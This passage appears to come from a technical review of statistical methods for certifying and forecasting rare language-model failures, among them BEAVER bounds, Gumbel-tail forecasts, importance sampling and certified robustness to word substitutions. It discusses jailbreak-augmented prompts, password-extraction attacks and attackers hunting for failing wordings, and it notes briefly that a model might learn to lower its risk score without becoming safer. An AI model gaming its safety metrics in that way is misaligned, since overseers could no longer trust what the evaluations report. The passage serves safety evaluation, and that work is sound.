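Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to write new specifications for models that take images as well as text. A driving simulator rendered random scenes from the driver's viewpoint, and the model answered one fixed question about each. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each based on a reported 200 scenes.

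| Scene | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Object recognition | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Object recognition | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues highlight the result for Qwen2-VL on right turns in the rain, where they certify that at most 10% of responses are safe. The question was "Is a right turn possible?", and the road was always clear, so the right answer was always yes. The model erred by ruling out a turn it could have made, in one case because of poor visibility. They describe this as more cautious than necessary, so it is odd to call these responses unsafe, even though they show a severe failure of accuracy.

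LLaVA's braking result in clear weather looks more dangerous. The program puts a barrier ahead of the car in about half the scenes, and the question in each prompt is whether the car needs to stop. A model that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time, but LLaVA was right at most 30% of the time. In one scene with a barrier in plain view, its answer was that the road was clear.

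The sample size is also slightly in doubt. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which is impossible with 200 scenes but matches 208 correct out of 250. The published intervals for both of its right-turn results also fit 250 scenes. The question never changed and the model always took its most likely next word, so these certificates cover variation in the scenes but not in the question's wording or in random sampling of the model's answers.

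### Bounding all the replies to one prompt

When replies are random, one reply per prompt shows little about how often that prompt fails. *BEAVER* bounds that rate for a single prompt without sampling replies, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.

Its authors give a toy example in which a user asks for a command that lists files, and any reply containing a dangerous command such as "rm", which deletes files, is forbidden. The model starts its reply with "ls" 60% of the time, "echo" 15% and "rm" 12%, with the rest spread over other openings. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most likely reply that it has not yet dealt with. If the reply is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is finished, BEAVER checks whether it is acceptable. At any point,

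(total probability of finished acceptable replies) ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 − (total probability of finished forbidden replies)

After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found three acceptable replies with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one forbidden reply with a probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable reply therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. Unresolved replies account for the remaining 0.33, and each has a probability of at most 0.08, the tolerance chosen for the example. BEAVER can lower the upper bound to 0.83 by rejecting a reply as soon as a forbidden command appears, because no continuation can make it acceptable.

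These bounds have no failure probability δ because they are deterministic. The paper also proves that no method that extends one unfinished reply at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs. But the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, and the tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens. Refusals are particularly difficult because a model can phrase them in many ways, each too unlikely for BEAVER to resolve. The method also requires next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through an API.

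### Covering both prompts and replies

To cover both levels of randomness, an evaluator can draw prompts from a program and run BEAVER on each. *BEAVER* did this for five open models, using prompts that each combined an ordinary request with a random adversarial system prompt. The paper counted a prompt as risky if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of the model's replies to it would be bad, then applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky prompts among 300. The table shows the lower limits, at 95% confidence, on the share of risky prompts.

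| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

This statement is about a tail over prompts, and sampling one reply per prompt cannot establish it. If 10% of all replies are bad, every prompt might fail 10% of the time, or a tenth of the prompts might fail every time.

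These limits are only lower limits on the share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves some prompts unresolved and the count treats them as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, 54 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were unresolved. Applying the same method to the safe prompts gives an upper limit of about 58% on the share of risky ones, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 58%. The results also cover only the requests built into the programs: 50 for email addresses, 32 for code and 50 for toxic text.

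Lumos combines the two levels differently, by averaging BEAVER's bounds over the prompts. For n numbers between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, it adds this margin to the average upper bound, and subtracts the corresponding margin from the average lower bound:

√(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Chaudhary and colleagues used this approach to test whether models reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They took the first ten requests in their dataset and wrote a program for each that adds random jailbreak instructions, then drew 50 prompts per program. They conclude that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of disclosing private email information under these adversarial distributions.

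The 24% figure is an average over ten very different results. For three of the requests, the upper bound on the probability of a private reply was 0.209. This is the margin for n = 50 and δ = 0.025 when every number in the sample is zero, so BEAVER must have found that the model disclosed an address almost every time on all 50 prompts. For the other seven, the upper bound was 1, which is compatible with no disclosure. The average upper bound is therefore 0.76, and subtracting it from 1 gives 24%. Each of the three informative bounds could be wrong with a probability of up to 2.5%, so adding these up gives 92.5% confidence in the average rather than the stated 95%.

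The average upper bound was also 0.76 without the jailbreaks, so the 24% is not evidence that the jailbreaks caused the disclosures. The 24% is also hard to reconcile with a further check, in which Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one reply per prompt and 94% to 99% of replies kept the information private. They attribute the difference to the models' default sampling settings, which BEAVER does not use. But if nearly every reply to three requests in ten discloses an address, ordinary sampling should usually produce a disclosure for those requests. Perhaps the two checks counted different things as a disclosure.

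### An average over the program's prompts

Most of these certificates bound an average failure rate, which can be low even if some prompts always fail. Suppose a model fails every time on 1% of a program's prompts and never on the rest. In a typical test of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, ten fail, and the 95% interval for the rate of acceptable behaviour runs from 98.2% to 99.5%. This interval contains the true rate of 99%, but the loss on the worst prompt is 1.

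Failures of this kind are particularly useful to attackers. Someone who tries 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure, and can reuse any such prompt indefinitely.

As with rare bad wordings, a test may miss the failing prompts. The random prefixes in the bias certificates are an extreme case. A random prefix could be any jailbreak of the chosen length, even an undiscovered one. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prefixes, so a sample will almost never contain a particular one. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their certificates as covering average-case behaviour.

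### Whether a written distribution is the right one

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates, which bound how often a model fails, are the strongest guarantee now attainable for deployed models. Older methods verify a neural network by analysing its internal calculations to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. For large language models, they write, such proofs are too slow and imprecise, and they require access to parameters that companies keep secret. A guarantee that no prompt ever causes a failure would also usually be false, since attackers keep finding prompts that do. They cite Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 models as a sign that industry has adopted statistical certificates. A joint centre of Amazon and the University of Illinois helped fund the work.

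The argument is convincing for models behind an API, where a tester sees only prompts and replies. It is weaker for open models and for developers testing their own models, because BEAVER gives bounds that hold with certainty for individual prompts. Claims about a population of prompts too large to check in full must still rely on sampling.

A more serious objection is that the program's distribution may not match the prompts real users write. In the BEAVER test prompts, each extra jailbreak instruction had a 5% chance of appearing after any given sentence, and there is no reason to think attackers write this way. Such choices can determine the result. A driving model that always answers "stop" is right 50% of the time if the program puts a barrier in half the scenes, but only 10% of the time if it puts one in a tenth of the scenes.

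Chaudhary and colleagues reply that a written specification can be inspected and revised. Safety researchers and policymakers who are not engineers could audit it, and evaluators can update it as new attacks appear. For example, changing the weather in the driving program takes one line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote correct Lumos programs for all six of the paper's main examples from plain-English descriptions, although Chaudhary and colleagues had to refine the descriptions up to three times. *BEAVER* adds that a company adopting an open model could recompute the certificate for the prompts it expects to serve.

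A poor prompt distribution is easier to notice and correct when an evaluator has written it out as a program. But a Lumos program leaves the probabilities of the items to a separate function, so the program alone shows which prompts are possible but not how likely each one is. An auditor would need the program, that function and the judge.

A developer who can revise the program can also choose one that makes the model look good. The developer could test the model on 20 programs and publish only the best interval, which would raise the same problem as picking the best of 20 system prompts without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even a valid interval would be of little use if the developer had chosen the program because its prompts were easy. Publishing the program and its probabilities before testing would prevent selective reporting and make it easier to spot a program chosen for its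 easy prompts.

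## Forecasting failures rarer than any seen in the test

A distribution-free bound based on n test prompts cannot rule out failure rates much below one in n. If 1,000 randomly drawn queries produce no failure, the zero-exceedance rule limits the failure rate to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures per million queries. Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

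Extreme-value forecasts predict failures rarer than any in the test by assuming that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. An evaluator can use one to estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be after testing 1,000. However, the evaluator cannot attach a failure probability δ to the forecast, because the sample cannot confirm the assumption.

### A line through the ten riskiest queries

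If an evaluator samples one reply per query and none is harmful, the result doesn't show which queries were most likely to produce a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
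2. Rank the m tested queries by score. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest one as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. Using 999 queries makes the shares round numbers. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is one in 100 million. The fitted line is ln(share) = −3.32ψ − 14.28.

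| Share of queries at or above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | Tenth-highest in the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ | Highest in the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p halves. So although no tested query was likely to produce a harmful reply, the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce one about a tenth of the time.

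The method assumes a Gumbel limit, which is one of the limits that the extreme-value theorem allows. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to the scaling laws of model training, which is suggestive but not a proof. Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range of a real forecast. A normal distribution, for example, has a Gumbel limit, but its tail thins out faster and faster, so extending a straight line from it gives forecasts that are too high.

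### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal.

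On average, the line's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. The other 28% must then have been off by at least 3.4 orders on average, although mostly in cases where the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance, and the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

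The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Queries tested | Line, forecasting 10,000 | Log-normal, forecasting 10,000 | Line, forecasting 90,000 | Log-normal, forecasting 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

With only 100 queries, the line was no better than the log-normal fit at forecasting for 10,000 queries. The figures for 90,000 are noisier because 100,000 queries allow only one deployment set of that size per substance. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900 were within one order of magnitude of the actual value.

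A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled replies instead of a fixed sentence and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest.

Another experiment used about 100,000 model-written system prompts for ordinary assistants and measured the probability of a misaligned answer, such as one that seeks power, to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

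All these forecasts are for more prompts of the kind already tested. The queries about each substance came from one model following one instruction, and the ones tested were a random subset. The results give no evidence about substances beyond the nineteen tested or about queries from human attackers, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the query distribution.

### Measuring very small probabilities

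A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful output, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Sampling replies avoids this problem, but an evaluator would need tens of thousands of them to measure a probability of one in 10,000. Rico Angell and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

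Their method is importance sampling. The evaluator samples replies from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each reply. With k sampled replies xᵢ, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ under the original model) / P(xᵢ under the altered model)

where h is 1 if a judge model calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 replies are harmful and each is 4,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then (200/4,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator had sampled 500 replies from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

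Angell and colleagues tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open models, and compared the estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The two generally agreed, but importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The 10,000 samples also showed that checking a single reply can miss harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but at least one sampled reply was harmful for 74%.

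Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it through an API. It also needs a very accurate judge, because if the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 may be due entirely to false alarms. If the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful reply that the original gives, most estimates will be too low.

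*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) provides separate tools for finding rare replies and estimating their probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues. A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, reports a method that significantly outperforms importance sampling on prompts written to provoke failures.

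### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each request. It refused for four requests, which left 309. The paraphrases were not attempts to get around safety training, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst paraphrase.

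The highest of 25 noisy estimates is partly luck, so sampling new replies is a useful check. With 100 new replies per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests in a subset of 100, and to 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Some of the published rewrites leave out part of the original request, so wording alone may not explain the whole difference.

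They also used the estimates to forecast the risk on "unseen queries". If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and compared the forecast with the other 70%. They report that the two agreed well at different thresholds.

This is a weaker test than the phrase "unseen queries" suggests. On average, a random split puts 7.5 rewrites of each request in the first group and 17.5 in the second. A given request has about a one in 7,500 chance (0.7²⁵) of having no rewrites in the first group, so almost certainly all 309 requests appear in both. The forecast therefore concerned new wordings of known requests. Neither the main text nor the appendix on forecasting discusses this overlap, but it follows from the random split. Testing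 new requests would require keeping all the rewrites of each request in the same group, for instance by using 93 requests for the forecast and 216 for the check.

The forecast also doesn't extrapolate. The appendix introduces extreme-value theory but uses only the observed distribution of estimates, without fitting a tail. Above the highest estimate in the first group, the observed F is 1, so the forecast chance of exceeding that estimate is zero for any number of queries. The riskiest of all 7,725 rewrites falls in the second group 70% of the time, and the method then rules out a risk that high.

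### When the line points to the wrong place

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the main later test of the Gumbel-tail forecast, found it too low. The test used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, and measured how likely a model was to start its reply with an offensive word. It covered eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and fitted each line to the ten highest scores from 44 prompts. Every model had some deployment sizes at which the forecast was typically too low. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was a median of 5 to 246 times the forecast over 200 random draws. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

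That is a severe test, because ten of the 44 prompts make up nearly a quarter of the sample, which is hardly a tail. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries. But the errors here were mostly in the dangerous direction, and Schwarzer and Niekum explain several ways such errors can arise.

A forecast from a line fitted to ten points is noisy even when the tail is perfectly straight. With 44 tested prompts and 891 later ones, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the number of later prompts by a factor of 25. The fitted line also rises too steeply on average. In the worked example, if the true one-in-100,000 query had an elicitation probability of 10%, the average forecast score would correspond to about 29%. This upward bias may explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only about a third of the time. Fitting more points usually reduces the noise, but the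 added points come from less extreme prompts, which may not lie on the same line as the worst ones.

Beyond the sample, the worst scores may also climb faster than the line, which makes the forecast too low, or level off, which makes it too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 replies to forecast the toxicity ratings of 50,000. Their forecasts were too high by about three times as much as noise would explain, probably because the ratings approach a ceiling that the smaller sample had not reached.

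A separate cluster of bad prompts can do more damage. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of a kind that always produces a harmful reply. A test of 999 queries has an 82% chance of including none of these, which would leave the worked example's forecast of 10% unchanged. But a deployment of 100,000 queries would include about 20 of them. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built a similar situation with a model that had to keep a password secret. They used an algorithm to optimise about 0.3% of the prompts for extracting the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these and the 891 later prompts usually contained at least one. A better formula can't solve this problem if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

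Finally, users may change after the test. In the password experiment, testing only the mildest type of prompt and then deploying on the other types more than quadrupled the forecast's squared error. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst scores in a large enough deployment. A change in users too small to notice in a test can therefore make a forecast for millions of queries badly wrong.

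Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to extrapolate. On the toxic prompts, a cautious version of this training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Their first training runs on these prompts also lowered the error, but the models' replies collapsed, in most cases into strings of asterisks. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and recommend checking for this with measurements not used in training.

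### Reaching the tail in stages

If the prompts come from a known random process, an evaluator can search for rare failures directly instead of extrapolating. Eshra and colleagues define such a process with a fixed rule that turns a list of random numbers into a string of tokens. Their method, RareTrap, starts with ordinary random prompts and keeps the worst fraction p₀. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and keeps only the changes that leave a prompt above the current severity threshold. It again keeps the worst fraction of the resulting prompts, all of which are at least as bad as the threshold.

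The estimated probability is the product of the shares from each stage. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 30% of the final set reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long replies for ten open models and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

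The method works best when bad prompts have slightly less bad neighbours. Small changes might never reach an isolated cluster of bad prompts, so this search could fail for the same reason as the fitted line. The prompts are also unlike anything a typical user would write. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions and caution against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

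### Using a forecast and a bound together

A developer can calculate a forecast and a distribution-free bound from the same test. In the worked example, the highest elicitation probability among 999 queries was one in 10,000. Under the zero-exceedance rule, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of queries have a higher probability. Since no probability can exceed 1, the average over all queries is then at most about 0.31%. A deployment of 100,000 queries with one reply each should therefore produce no more than about 310 harmful replies on average.

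Averaging the elicitation probabilities along the fitted line gives a much lower forecast, with about 0.6 harmful replies expected and a 43% chance of at least one. The bound is over 500 times as high because it allows for every possible tail, including one with a hidden cluster. For example, if one query in 5,000 always failed, the deployment would produce about 20 harmful replies, far more than the forecast but well within the bound.

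The forecast and the bound support different decisions. A developer who cannot accept even one harmful reply has good reason to act on a 43% forecast, even though the test produced no failures and the bound does not estimate what is likely. A reassuring forecast deserves less trust, because it would be just as low if the test had missed a cluster of failures. If 310 harmful replies would be unacceptable, the developer needs a larger test or another safeguard, even when the forecast is low.

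Testing another 10,000 queries would also check the line. If the line is right, the highest elicitation probability among them should be around 1%. A single maximum is noisy, but a value of 80% would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. If nothing exceeds the forecast, the zero-exceedance limit on the share of worse queries still falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

Forecasts can also help a developer choose how to generate test queries. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. In 63% of cases, the forecast correctly identified which model would find the riskier query, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking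 the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which would replace some of the extrapolation with data from users.

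## What a bound means when the set of prompts has not been defined

Every bound discussed so far applies to prompts drawn in a particular way. Published claims often omit how the prompts were drawn and refer to "all prompts" or "any phrasing", which can mean at least four things.

| "All prompts" could mean | Does it have probabilities? | Can an evaluator sample from it? | What would a bound assert? |
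|---|---|---|---|
| Every string of text | Only if someone invents them | Yes, but nearly every draw is gibberish | How the model handles gibberish |
| Every wording with the same meaning | No | Only after choosing a generator | The worst loss over a set that nobody can list |
| Whatever a given paraphrasing model writes | Yes, fixed by the model, its instructions and its sampling settings | Yes, as often as needed | How often that paraphraser's wordings do badly |
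| Whatever users send | Yes, but they are unknown and change over time | Only from logs | How often users like those in the logs get a bad reply |

The worst case over all strings is of little interest, because a model that follows instructions will have a loss near 1 on some of them, such as "Answer the next question wrongly".

People usually have in mind the set of all wordings with the same meaning, but "99% of wordings" is undefined for that set. The percentage would depend on whether a version with "please" counts as a separate wording and how much weight it gets. An evaluator who samples from a paraphrasing model settles these questions without noticing. An evaluator who uses a program to generate prompts also settles them, but the choices are written down in the program.

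A paraphraser's instructions can also exclude wordings that users would use. Lunardi and colleagues told their paraphraser to avoid negations, so their results provide little evidence about people who ask which of several options is not true. The paraphraser also refused to reword 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language.

### From a paraphraser to users

Suppose an evaluator draws 299 independent paraphrases of one request, and none gets a loss above 0.3. The zero-exceedance rule then gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of the paraphraser's wordings have a higher loss. What this implies for users depends on how their wordings differ from the paraphraser's.

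Let Q(w) be the probability that the paraphraser writes wording w, P(w) the probability that a user does, and A the set of wordings with a loss above 0.3. If users are at most B times as likely as the paraphraser to send any given wording, then

P(A) = Σ P(w) ≤ B × Σ Q(w) = B × Q(A), with both sums over the wordings in A

With B = 20, the 1% bound becomes 20%. The true share could be that high, because users might favour the wordings the model handles badly. The confidence is still 95%, provided B is right.

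If the total variation distance between the two distributions is d, then by definition

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + d

The bound is then 1% + d, or 6% if d is 0.05. Drawing more paraphrases can compensate for the ratio but not for the distance. With B = 20, drawing 5,990 clean paraphrases instead of 299 would lower the bound for users to 1%. With d = 0.05, the bound would stay above 5% however many paraphrases the evaluator drew.

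If users send a wording that the paraphraser never produces, no finite B exists and the test gives no bound for that wording. Suppose 5% of users write such wordings and the ratio is at most 20 for all others. The model could fail for all of that 5%, which adds 5 percentage points and brings the overall bound to 25%.

Wordings from real users are far more informative than paraphrases here. If 14 wordings drawn at random from users' logs all have a loss of 0.3 or less, then with 95% confidence at most 19.3% of users' wordings have a loss above 0.3. This bound is slightly tighter than the one from 299 paraphrases with B = 20, and it needs no assumption about B. When only unscored user queries are available, the reweighting method of Zollo and colleagues can estimate the ratios.

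### How far simulated users are from real ones

An evaluator cannot establish an upper limit on B or d from a sample of wordings without further assumptions, since rare wordings might have much larger ratios. But the evaluator can show that B or d is large by using a rule that scores texts from 0 to 1 and comparing the average scores of the users' and the paraphraser's wordings. For any such rule, the two averages differ by at most d, and the users' average is at most B times the paraphraser's.

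Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report such scores in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They had language models play the user on tasks that real people had brought to a chatbot, then trained classifiers to tell the real users' messages from the simulated ones. A classifier trained on many simulators gave real conversations an average score of 84.3% for being real, and gave conversations simulated by GPT-5.6-Sol 3.8%. This puts d at about 0.80 or more and B at about 22 or more. A tail bound of 1% certified with this simulator would therefore weaken, for real users, to at best 81% using the distance or 22% using the ratio.

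UserLM-2.0, the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained to sound natural, scored 36.1%, so d is still at least about 0.48. In a stricter test, they trained a separate classifier for each simulator. Real conversations scored 96.4% on average across these classifiers, while UserLM-2.0 scored 9.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.3%.

These figures are for whole conversations with several user messages, which are easier to tell apart than single prompts. Differences in style also may not affect the loss. Real users used a median of 34 words to convey each part of a task and GPT-5.6-Sol used 83, but a model might answer both kinds of prompt equally well.

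In tests of AI agents, though, the choice of user changes the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with human ones and found that most general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with humans, while models specialised in simulating users made it look less successful. A bound based on a general-purpose model playing the user is therefore more likely to be too favourable than too strict.

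### Users who search for a bad wording

A bound on the share of prompts that get bad replies assumes that senders do not choose prompts for the replies they produce. Someone who wants a bad reply will try several wordings and keep the one that works.

The density ratio covers the mildest form of this, in which a person draws k wordings from the paraphraser and keeps the worst. The chance of keeping any particular wording is at most k times its chance in a single draw, so B is at most k. If a single draw has a 1% chance of being bad, the ratio limits the chance of finding a bad wording in 20 draws to 20%. The exact probability is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

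Most attackers do better than that, because they learn from each reply or copy a wording that someone else has posted. If the paraphraser writes that wording once in a billion draws and the attacker sends it every time, B is a billion and the bound is useless. The 299 clean draws still describe the paraphraser correctly, but they guarantee nothing about this attacker. To cover this case, the evaluator needs a guarantee that holds for every prompt in a set, whatever its probability.

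### Trying every item on a list

If the set is small enough, the evaluator can test all of it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) makes such a set explicit with a grammar for prompt formats. A format consists of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the style of any numbering. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels, apart from capitalisation. The grammar defines both the set and what counts as the same meaning, but it leaves out every change of words.

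Suppose such a grammar has 5 separators, 4 styles of capitalisation, 3 kinds of spacing and 6 numbering styles, which makes 360 formats. The evaluator runs all of them on 1,000 randomly drawn questions. By Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, each format's true accuracy is at most

√(ln(360/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 6.7 percentage points

below its measured accuracy, for all 360 at once and with 95% confidence. If the lowest measured accuracy is 70%, no format has a true accuracy below 63.3%. This is a real worst-case guarantee for average accuracy, and a user who hunts through the formats cannot get around it. A user with a single question still can, because the average may hide a format that fails on that question.

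Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, looks for the best and worst formats in a random sample from their grammar rather than testing every format, because each additional format adds to the cost. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the format with the most extreme value on another batch of questions. Most of the testing therefore goes to formats that seem likely to be the best or worst. Across 53 tasks, with 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by a median of 6.4 points and by as much as 56 points, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

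These spreads are only lower bounds when the grammar allows more than 320 formats. If the evaluator scored all 320 in full, they could use the zero-exceedance rule to conclude that at most 0.93% of the grammar's formats do worse than the worst of the 320. The rule would not apply directly to the format FormatSpread picks as the worst, because FormatSpread tests formats unevenly and may have missed a worse one in the sample.

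### Certificates for word substitutions

Swapping words for synonyms can produce too many versions of a sentence to check one by one. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. Since 2019, researchers have tried to prove that a classifier gives the same answer to all of them.

One approach proves a limit on how much the output can change when the numerical representations of the words move within a fixed range. These bounds have no failure probability, but they depend on the details of the network. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) tightens them by limiting the curvature of the output as well as its slope, but derives them only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, two older types of text classifier. It defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in a numerical representation of the vocabulary. The paper acknowledges that many certified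 defences assume knowledge of the attacker's synonyms, which is often unrealistic.

Randomised smoothing works without access to the network. It hides most of the words at random, fills the gaps, classifies the result, and repeats this many times to get a majority vote. If two texts of n words differ in d places and the procedure leaves s words visible, the two look identical whenever all the differing words are hidden. The share of votes for any answer can therefore change by at most

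Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

If a 20-word text has two words left visible, an attacker who changes four words can shift at most 37% of the votes (Δ = 0.37). An answer with at least 90% of the vote keeps at least 53%, so it still wins. With five changed words, Δ rises to 0.45, and an answer with 90% could fall to 45%, so the method can't certify it. If ten words were visible, changing a single word could shift half the votes, and the method could certify nothing. A text with most of its words missing is hard to classify, so researchers have put much effort into filling the gaps well.

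In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies of each text. They first shortened the text to its most important words, filled the gaps with synonyms, and kept only the largest group of copies with similar meanings. Their certificates covered an average of 1.6 changed words for sentences from film reviews, 3.5 for news items and 1.2 for school mathematics problems.

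These numbers may be a poor measure of robustness to rewording. They apply to the majority vote, not to a single reply from the model, so a company would need many calls per query to benefit. They don't cover changes in length or word order, only replacements of individual words, and they include replacements that change the meaning. Read literally, a certificate for replacing any one word of a mathematics problem means that the answer would stay the same if someone changed one of the numbers in the problem.

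The proof also requires the filler words to depend only on the visible words. But Wang and colleagues describe the fillers as synonyms of the hidden words, so two texts that differ in a hidden word can get different fillers. The stated bound on the votes doesn't appear to cover that case, or the later selection of the largest group. Chaudhary and colleagues call substitutions from word lists "toy specifications", which seems a fair label when people can rewrite prompts freely.

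### A bound for every prompt at once

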